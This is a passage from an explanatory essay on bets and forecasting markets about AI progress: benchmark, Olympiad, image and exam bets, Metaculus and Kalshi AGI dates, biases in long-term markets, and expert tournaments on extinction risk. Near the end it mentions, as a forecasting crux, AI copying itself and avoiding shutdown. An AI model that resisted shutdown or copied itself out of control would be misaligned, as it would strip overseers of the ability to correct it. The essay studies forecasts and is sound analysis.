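| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed | Still a sound prediction |
| A Tesla that drives itself 100,000 miles for each major mistake | Most people drive further than that in their lives, so the bar was lower than he had realised |

Two people accepted, one for each deadline. Other readers complained that the bet didn't contradict the post it answered. The post put the chance of dangerous AI at a little over 30%, but the 2030 terms made sense only for someone who saw a 75% chance of at least two milestones being met. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should find them much more likely. That is true, but it may not raise the chance to 75%. Suppose a reader gives dangerous AI a 30%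 chance by 2030 and is sure that it would bring two milestones with it. To reach 75% overall, she must also give the milestones a 64% chance if dangerous AI doesn't arrive, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 is about 0.75. She could agree with everything in the post without believing that. The 2026 terms required only 50%, but they expired nine months into the post's three-to-seven-year window.

She might not even be sure about the milestones. The original poster thought that an AI could improve itself through brilliant software engineering while still understanding video poorly, so self-driving cars and dishwashing robots could come later. Another critic said that offering even odds on such a list within four years was itself a forecast of rapid progress. Barnett answered that he saw a huge gap between doing well on a few tests and reshaping the economy. The two sides may therefore have disagreed less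 about the tests, which were all the bet covered, than about what would follow from them. The bet was also a poor investment, since someone who staked $3,000 until 2030 and won would earn 33% in nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year.

Within months a Google model far exceeded the previous MATH record of 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that a calculator website could solve some of them. Until then he had relied on other people's descriptions of the test, and he hadn't noticed that the old record belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. One of his opponents offered to bet again at the same odds on a harder test, but Barnett no longer trusted himself to choose one.

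Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December. Barnett hadn't lost yet, but he thought he could now win only on a technicality. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, though he doubted that it had passed 80% on all 57 subjects. One of the winners accepted the money, promised to spend it on AI safety research, and reserved the right to return it if the world turned out better than expected. By 2025 AI had reached the mathematics and benchmark milestones, but not the ones for the robot and the Tesla.

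In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett said he lost because his timelines had been too long and because he had chosen the milestones without checking where existing trends would lead. Only the first reason concerns the belief he was trying to test. A reader told him that he should now accept the forecast in the fire-alarm post. Barnett refused because his forecast depended on what AI was supposed to do. In the previous two years, he had moved his median date for AI that does very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047.

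He was surprised that so few people had taken the bet when his side was so weak. Another reader pointed out that dozens of LessWrong members with short timelines must have seen the offer, and wondered whether they believed what they said. Barnett thought most of them hadn't looked at the tests either.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Barnett's fifth milestone was already the subject of another bet. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, looked for a way to test their disagreement about how AI will transform the world. Christiano expects a period of very fast economic growth first, while Yudkowsky thinks the world may end before its economy has ever doubled in four years. They couldn't find a clear disagreement about this that would be resolved in time, but they did find one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's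 best school students spend two days on six problems.

Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and 4% that it would solve the hardest problem at one of them. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% to gold. They staked no money. Christiano announced that if AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, which means that his forecast had made the result twice as likely:

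P(gold, according to Yudkowsky) / P(gold, according to Christiano) = 0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

An onlooker who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much, a split of 67% to 33%. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.84/0.92, and the split should have been only about 52% to 48% in Christiano's favour. One reader thought a factor of two was far too strong for a question neither man had studied, and suggested 1.05. Christiano agreed it would be reasonable to update very little.

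Christiano also invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, which would have let Yudkowsky gain more if he was right. At 50%, the factor would have been more than six. Yudkowsky didn't raise his number, and the 16% that Christiano held him to meant that he too expected AI to fail. A reader who posted an estimate of 30% did better than either of them.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that experimental models had each solved five of that year's six problems. Each scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly enough for gold. Prediction markets had put a low probability on this, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Neither model solved the sixth problem, so his prediction of only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem held up. Google's AlphaProof had solved a hard problem in 2024, but it took more time than the students get. Yudkowsky had given no probability for the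 hardest problem, so the two men's forecasts on it can't be compared.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains why the gold medals were less informative than they looked. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 the five that AI solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50, one of only three such problems since 2000. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40, so the five solutions showed no new ability. The sixth problem was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI was impressed by the reliability of the models, which had one chance to submit each proof and made no logical errors in the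 five.

Christiano had foreseen something like this in 2022. He explained that he thought AI was twice as likely to win gold as to solve the hardest problem because it would have four attempts, and one of the four papers might well be easy for a machine. A former silver medallist told him the gap should be wider still. The medallist thought a specialised program could have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving its sixth problem.

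Epoch AI asked a different question from the one the bettors faced: what did the July results add to what people knew in June 2025? Most of the surprise had come before then, as AlphaProof solved four problems in 2024 and ordinary language models steadily improved. AI had advanced much further than Christiano expected in early 2022. The unsolved sixth problem is weak evidence about AI's limits now that OpenAI's models have solved dozens of open research problems.

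Christiano had also written in advance that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to superintelligence, from 30% to 50%. These are large changes for someone who would give Yudkowsky only one bit of credit for winning. He thought an AI good enough for gold would be direct evidence about AI, whoever had predicted it. But he considered the bet a weak test of his general outlook against Yudkowsky's, because both were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems and he had never worked in the field. When the market on the bet paid out, one reader said they had lost track of what the original disagreement was about.

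### Five pictures for $100

In June 2022 Scott Alexander was trying out DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator. It drew most of the things he asked for but combined them wrongly. For example, it put lipstick meant for a fox on an astronaut. He thought a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and expected them to disappear with "a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor disagreed. He thought the errors occurred because DALL-E 2 had no internal model of the world, and that truly fixing them would be about as hard as building AGI.

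Alexander and his opponent bet $100 at even odds on what the best image generator could do on 1 June 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, from July 2025, reprints the terms. The generator would make ten images for each of five descriptions, such as a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, for three of the five descriptions, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disputes.

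Vitor soon regretted allowing ten attempts. In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, he said that counting only the best image made the task too easy, but that he wouldn't try to withdraw over it. He was right that it made the task much easier. A generator that got each description right only one time in ten would have had a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 77% chance of managing this for the three descriptions out of five needed to win the bet.

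| Date | Generator | Descriptions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to outside judges |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| Late 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, 4 according to a LessWrong user |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

After three months Alexander announced that he had won his three-year bet. Readers objected that the bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe and that a farmer's red basketball was closer to orange. Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labelling company called Surge, had his staff examine the pictures, and they accepted only one of the five. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the deadline.

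Forecasters were also too optimistic. The 85 people who answered the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance that a generator would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. In January 2024 he accepted only two pictures, and traders who had bet on a win insulted him. Scores also depended heavily on the judge. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, gave Imagen 3 four out of five, failing only the raven. Alexander, judging pictures from the same generator, also failed the fox because it wore no lipstick.

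GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt, so Alexander didn't need the generous rule about ten images. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, after deciding that a ball in a yellowish picture could count as red. Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms slightly to suit the generators, and had claimed victory, retracted the claim and then claimed it again, all without consulting him. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander apologised for forgetting that he was betting against a real person.

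Alexander and Marcus then disagreed about what the win showed. Alexander's post began by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their systems on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He offered a new bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

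Simple tests count against the suspicion about training. One Astral Codex Ten reader changed the colours and shapes in an old test of stacked blocks and got a correct picture. The same reader also got a correct picture of a horse riding a cowboy, another request that Marcus had used against earlier systems. Marcus had a stronger case about the word "master". Alexander's post included a failed attempt at a more complicated fox, and he suggested that AI loses track of long descriptions much as people do. The bet shows that ordinary research fixed the errors that Vitor thought would need something close to AGI, but five pictures can't establish how far the new ability extends.

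Alexander's original forecast was also too optimistic. He expected the problem to go away within months, but more than a year and a half later, Chen judged that DALL-E 3 still fell short. Alexander still won because the bet had a three-year deadline.

### Caplan's midterms

Bryan Caplan had a long winning record in bets, built partly on expecting little to change, and he took the same approach to AI. In late 2022 ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. By then Barnett had decided that he would probably lose his earlier bet against rapid progress, and he now bet in favour of it.

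Each man staked $500, and Barnett paid his in advance. By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI earns an A on at least five. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace an unfair exam with an older one.

Within three months, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. An A required 60, and only three students had done better. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. That explains why he had liked the bet, since an AI with a 50% chance of an A on each exam has only an 11% chance (7/64) of getting at least five As in six exams. After GPT-4's result, he put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, and only through luck.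 The odds had almost exactly reversed, since an AI with a 90% chance of an A on each exam still falls short 11% of the time.

Caplan briefly suspected that GPT-4 had learned the answers from his blog. In April 2023 he tried it on an exam for a completely new course, and it got the highest mark in the class, 74 out of 90. "This is the real deal," he wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

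The marks are open to question. On the first exam, GPT-4 got full marks only on two questions about what particular economists had written. When it had to work out how licensing would affect mechanics' wages, it got the supply and demand wrong and scored 3 out of 10. On the second exam, it lost marks for not criticising a universal basic income as strongly as Caplan does. A reader objected that Caplan was deducting points for political disagreement. If so, the bias favoured Caplan, who had $500 at stake, and GPT-4 got its A in spite of it. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the first exam himself and also gave it an A, though not by a huge margin.

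Caplan said base rates had clearly failed him, but he didn't concede, and the formal test doesn't have to happen until 2029. In early 2025 Manifold traders gave him a 7% chance of winning. One exception doesn't refute the rule that only one technology in twenty lives up to its promises. But as a reader pointed out when Caplan announced the bet, someone who always applies that rule will be right 95% of the time and miss every technology that matters.

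### What the four results support

People who expected slow progress lost bets over GPT-4, two Olympiad models and an image generator, and more have lost since. In 2026 a LessWrong user who had suspected that much of the progress in language models was illusory conceded a bet after Claude Opus 4.6 did surprisingly well on a measure of how long a task AI can complete. Remmelt has in effect lost his bet on an AI crash too. According to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he stands to lose $5,000 or win $25,000. To win, he needs two of three things: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in some quarter. Both AI companies have far exceeded those figures, so even a stock-market crash this December would come too late to help him.

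The four main bets were not independent. The same few years of progress in language models decided most of them, Barnett took part in two, and the Olympiad medal counted in both his first bet and Christiano's. A sceptic who underestimated that progress would have lost several bets through a single mistake. The sceptics' four losses are therefore less surprising than losing four separate fair coin tosses, which would happen one time in sixteen.

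Counting only settled bets also favours the optimists, because a bet that AI will do something by a certain date can end as soon as AI does it, but the sceptic can't win until the deadline. Suppose people make ten bets in 2022 with deadlines at the end of 2032, and AI succeeds in five of them, one every two years from 2024. By the end of 2026 the optimists have won two and the sceptics none, although the final score will be 5–5. Barnett's concession and Caplan's bad news both came years early, and this effect makes such cases stand out. It matters less for the Olympiad, which AI won at the last of its four attempts, or for the pictures, which Alexander submitted on the final day.

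We also don't know how many similar disagreements never became bets. The people who offered bets were bloggers and researchers confident enough to risk embarrassment, and the people who accepted were mostly readers of the same few sites. Larger collections of forecasts are also skewed by who takes part. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which half the respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

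The sizes of the errors are more informative than the list of winners. Caplan expected AI to need about six years to reach an even chance of an A, and it got one in three months. Barnett conceded almost three years before his deadline. These large errors in the same direction are good evidence that well-informed people in 2022 underestimated how quickly AI would improve at written tests. Alexander's bet on pictures is a partial exception, because the optimist's own forecast was too early by more than a year, at least by Chen's marking.

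These results are evidence about the wider world only to the extent that tests track it. In 2025, the two milestones on Barnett's list that AI had not yet met were the two that required a machine to handle dishes and traffic. Even after conceding, Barnett thought AI would need decades to transform human life. Someone who lost all four bets could still take Moll's side in the August 2026 bet on economic growth, because they might accept that AI can pass any exam but doubt that this will produce 15% growth in a year.

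None of the four bets tested anyone's p(doom). A result is evidence of doom only if it is more likely in a world that AI will destroy than in one that it won't. An AI earning an A in labour economics is probably about equally likely in both. Christiano's promise to take a hard takeoff more seriously if AI won gold comes closest, since a sudden leap would leave people less time to correct mistakes. But that promise reflected his own judgment, before the contest, of what the medal would mean, and Yudkowsky's bit of credit was for a forecast about mathematics.

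## What do forecasting platforms say about AGI and extinction?

Forecasting platforms collect estimates of when AGI will arrive and whether people will survive it. In mid-2026, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in November 2030 and gave humans a 1% chance of being extinct five years after AGI. The expected arrival date has moved by years within a few months. The extinction estimate is hard to score fairly, because if humans died out, no forecaster would be alive to lose points for having been too optimistic.

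### The Metaculus dates

Metaculus has two main questions on AGI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). According to The Decoder, a weakly general system should be able to do tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. For example, it must solve the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game. A single system must pass every test and be able to explain how it works.

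The harder question opened in August 2020, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine and can send it images and audio. It must also have enough skill in robotics to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
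|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The largest move came earlier, when the median for weakly general AI fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder. The question was still open after January 2026 passed. In Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median was two years away at the end of 2024 and still two years away ten months later.

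Forecasts for the harder question moved back and forth. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was about five years away in February 2025, nearly eight in October, and just over four by mid-2026. The number of forecasters meanwhile grew from about 1,500 to 1,900, so part of the movement may come from newcomers with different opinions. A trader on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* noted that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues on the *AI 2027* scenario had also pushed their dates back in December 2025.

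The forecasters are also much less sure than a single date suggests. In mid-2026 they gave a 50% chance that general AI would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later.

Some of the forecasts seem inconsistent. Metaculus users expect weakly general AI in September 2027 and the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. That would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before they expect general AI. Medians can't be added exactly like this, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. The definitions may also contribute to the mismatch. The general AI question requires a system to assemble a model car, and a system could outthink everyone and still be unable to do that. The question about weakly general AI has a similar weakness, because it requires a system to play Montezuma's Revenge, and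 a company may see no reason to make its best system do so.

Forecasts can differ even when the questions use identical criteria. In December 2025 the Manifold copy showed 2036, while the Metaculus median was May 2033. Manifold's figure is an expected year, a type of average that a few very late forecasts pull upwards. If three people answer 2030, 2033 and 2060, their median is 2033 but their average is 2041.

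### Markets on announcements

Real-money markets on AGI pay out based on what companies announce rather than on a list of tests. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, displays several of Kalshi's markets. One market on Solflare, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, depends solely on OpenAI's word that it has done so. In April 2026, traders gave a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

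In a broader market, an announcement from any company counts. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must explicitly state that it has reached AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-level" don't count. In June 2026 the price was 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. An obscure start-up could settle this market with a press release, and a company that had built AGI might avoid the word for legal or political reasons. The price is therefore weak evidence of what AI will be able to do.

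Polymarket traders bet on whether OpenAI would announce in 2025 that it had achieved AGI. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* records $358,000 of trading by about 1,000 people, with "yes" selling for a tenth of a cent near the end. By comparison, Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week of 2026.

According to the LessWrong post *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, neither Polymarket nor Kalshi lists a market on human extinction. Manifold users can bet tokens on extinction and on people's beliefs about it. For example, one option in Manifold's market on AI in 2026 will settle at its creator's p(doom) at the end of the year. The creator's p(doom) was 25% in December 2025.

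### Locked-up money

In 2024, one market put the chance that humanity would be wiped out before 2030 at 30%. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) attributes such prices to a basic fault in long-term markets, where traders must lock up their money for years without earning interest. At 30%, a "no" contract cost 70 cents and, if it won, would have earned about 7% a year until the deadline. Many people expect as much from shares, so even someone who thought the price absurd had little reason to correct it.

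Suppose a market settles in ten years and a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in ten years is worth 1/1.04^10 to her today, or about 68 cents. If she thinks the event has a 1% chance of happening, a "no" contract is worth 99% of that to her, so she won't pay more than 67 cents for it. "No" costs 67 cents when "yes" costs 33, so the price can stay at 33% even if every trader agrees that the true chance is 1%.

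More generally, let *D* be today's value of a dollar paid at the deadline and *p* the trader's probability. Then

she buys "yes" only if it costs less than *Dp*, and "no" only if "yes" costs more than 1 − *D*(1 − *p*).

She doesn't trade between those two prices. The gap between them is always 1 − *D*, or 32 cents in this example, whatever probability she assigns. If she assigns 1%, the gap runs from 0.7 to 33 cents, so the price can be far above her estimate, but only slightly below it, without her trading. At 99%, it runs from 67 to 99.3 cents, and the reverse is true.

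The gap widens with time and with the return a trader could get elsewhere. This table shows the highest "yes" price that a trader who puts the probability at 1% would not bet against.

| Years until the market settles | If she can earn 4% elsewhere | If she can earn 10% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 12% | 26% |
| 5 | 19% | 39% |
| 10 | 33% | 62% |

These are limits on how wrong a price can be before she steps in. To predict where the price will settle, we also need to know which side finds it easier to trade. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes the economist Werner Antweiler's argument that the price will lean towards 50%. Suppose a "yes" contract is worth 20 cents. If it sells for 18, a buyer expects to make 2 cents on 18, a return of 11%. If it sells for 22, someone betting against it expects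 to make 2 cents on 78, a return of under 3%. The second trader is more likely to invest elsewhere, so overpricing lasts longer than underpricing.

Prices on the betting site Intrade followed this pattern. Maresca reports that Lionel Page and Robert Clemen examined more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 of its markets and found that prices were fairly accurate close to the deadline but biased towards 50% by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points further out. It is hard to know how much of this bias came from locked-up money, because people also know less about distant events.

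Maresca separated the two causes by simulating markets with language models as traders. The models received the same information whether the market settled in four days or two years, and he knew the true probability. The longer wait added only 0.72 points of bias, while an extension of Antweiler's theory predicted about 6. But language models may trade more sensibly than people, and two years is short compared with the wait on many AI questions. The longer wait had a bigger effect on how much the models invested. They put 75% of their wealth into the four-day markets and 17% into the two-year ones.

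Kalshi's announcement prices may show the same effect. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2031 added only two points, although it gives every company another year to build something it could call AGI. If having to lock up money holds down high prices on later deadlines, the 73% is too low. Thin trading could also explain the small increase.

Prices near zero can change for reasons unrelated to the event. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, another LessWrong post, describes a market on whether Kamala Harris would win Kentucky in 2024, an outcome its author gave a 0.1% chance. "Yes" rose from 0.3 cents in late October to about 1.5 cents on election day because people holding "no" badly wanted their cash back for other bets. Anyone who had bought "yes" in October could sell it for about five times the purchase price, even if Harris's chances had not improved.

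### Paying interest on bets

Markets can fix much of this by paying traders while they wait. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024. Polymarket introduced a 4% yield on some long-term political markets in September 2025, according to *Comparing changes in probabilities with changes on a 100-point scale*. A trader who could earn 4% in a savings account then gives up no interest by betting. In the ten-year example, she would pay almost 99 cents for "no", and a "yes" price of 33% would quickly collapse.

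Interest helps less if she could earn more elsewhere. If she expects 7% from shares and the market pays no interest, she would not bet against "yes" at any price up to about 50%. With 4% interest, that limit falls only to about 25%. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* makes a similar criticism of Interactive Brokers, a trading firm that pays slightly less than the US central bank's main interest rate. It estimates that over ten years, a trader needs an edge of about 20% to match ordinary investments.

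The interest also depends on the current price. In Maresca's example, a trader spends $500 on contracts at 50 cents each. If the price falls to 25 cents, she earns interest on only $250. Even so, in his simulations interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait, and the models put 62% of their wealth into the market instead of 17%.

Manifold has tried lending instead, which lets traders borrow tokens against an old bet and use them on a new one. In a comment on *Prediction Markets are Somewhat Overrated Within EA* (2022), one of Manifold's founders said that its loan schemes made long-term positions cheaper to hold. Metaculus doesn't need either remedy because its forecasters stake no money.

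### Bets that nobody can collect

Markets on extinction have another problem, which paying interest can't solve. A "yes" contract on human extinction pays only when its owner is dead, so it is worthless to her whether she gives extinction a 1% chance or 99%. This pushes the price towards zero, whereas locked-up money pushes it up. A prepaid doomsday bet avoids the problem by paying the pessimist first, but an ordinary market pays everyone after the question is resolved.

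The price of the "no" contract isn't much more informative about how likely extinction is. Suppose a trader has money she would otherwise leave in the bank at 4%. Both the bank deposit and a ten-year "no" contract are useful to her only if she survives, so her p(doom) cancels out. If the contract earns no interest, she should pay up to 68 cents for "no" even if she thinks extinction is likely. The "yes" price can therefore be anywhere up to 32 cents if people buy it to make a point or in the hope of reselling it. With full interest, the "yes" price should fall almost to zero, however likely extinction is.

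Forecasting without money has the same flaw. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is *q* but reports *f*. Her Brier penalty is *f*² if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, no one will be left to score her forecast. Her expected penalty is therefore (1 − *q*)*f*², which is smallest when she reports zero. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten says that Metaculus encourages forecasters to give their true beliefs on such questions. Many probably do, but the scoring gives them no incentive to. A reader of *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* had seen people bet against AI extinction for "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

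Survival also distorts prices on events that might lead to extinction. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* illustrates this with a die. Suppose you bet that it will land on 4, 5 or 6, and that you will die if it lands on 1. You should win half the time, but you can ignore the roll that kills you, because losing money won't matter then. Of the five rolls you survive, three win, so the bet is worth 60 cents on the dollar. In general, the break-even price is

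P(event and survival) / P(survival),

which is the probability of the event given that the bettor survives.

Bettors can't collect if the world ends, which makes the price too low in a market on nuclear war. Suppose that a nuclear weapon destroys a city in four of 100 equally likely futures, and that in one of those four the war ends the world. Bettors survive in 99 futures, three of which include a destroyed city, so the price should be 3/99, or about 3%, although the true chance of losing a city is 4%. A commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* thought that at least a quarter of such attacks would lead to general destruction, and that anyone using the price to make decisions should treat the risk as higher than the price implies.

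A bettor's winnings may also be useless even if she survives. An Australian reader of the LessWrong post expected his government to outlast most others in a nuclear war, but he hesitated to bet on such a war because the market would pay him in American dollars.

An event that makes extinction less likely should be overpriced for the same reason. The example in the LessWrong post is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of advanced chips and delay AGI. The post's calculation assumes a 3% chance that AI would end the world during 2025, or 0.2% if China invaded. Over that single year, the effect would raise a price of 9 cents only to 9.27. The distortion disappears if the market settles before the danger arrives, since the losers still have to pay.

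### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recruiting forecasters and paying them to explain their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, made forecasts and debated them in four stages. They could win prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

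Experts and superforecasters ended the tournament with very different estimates. On 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said that experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Karger cautioned that researchers don't yet know how best to collect forecasts of such unlikely events. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups were supposed to reach shared estimates by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. Despite months of argument and cash prizes, they didn't do so for most of the risks.

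The gap may partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers and to spend months on a tournament about them.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

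| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on the MATH problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on the MMLU test | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad is close to the 8% Paul Christiano gave in the bet he lost to Yudkowsky. The superforecasters' probability was about a quarter of the experts'. The experts, who were the more worried group, forecast better on AI, but these four results largely reflect the same rapid progress in language models. Across all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Most individual forecasters did worse than simple formulas that assumed either no change or a continuation of existing trends.

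The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. So a reader can't yet settle the argument about extinction by trusting whoever did best on short-term questions. Many more questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

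### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament's debates may have been too brief to change anyone's mind about AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried expert 31. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

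| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said that even these small changes had little to do with the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they still disagreed. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely, giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100.

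The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The worried experts expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be difficult. The worried experts reasoned that when a more intelligent species arrives, others often die out, as many large mammals did after humans spread. The groups' estimates of the chance of serious harm over the next thousand years, including huge falls in population or well-being, were much closer, at 30% and 40%.

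The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many abilities were even weaker cruxes, though they are the subject of almost all the public bets on exams, Olympiads and GDP.

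The study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), and readers drew opposite lessons from it. One reader on the EA Forum thought that a long argument that can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably wrong, since long arguments about the future usually are. But superforecasters' records come mostly from short-term questions about politics, and the superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought the result was inevitable because the organisers had picked people with extreme views. One of the sceptics replied that his group considered even a 0.1% to 1% risk frighteningly high.

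### A panel that reports every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry. It also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public to answer alongside them. Repeating the survey lets the institute follow the same people as AI changes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as a human worker, and outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system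 exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Because of the "if", an expert who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and puts half of that chance by 2050, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Her estimate wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. That is almost thirty years after the Metaculus median for general AI, but the two definitions differ so much that both forecasts could turn out roughly right.

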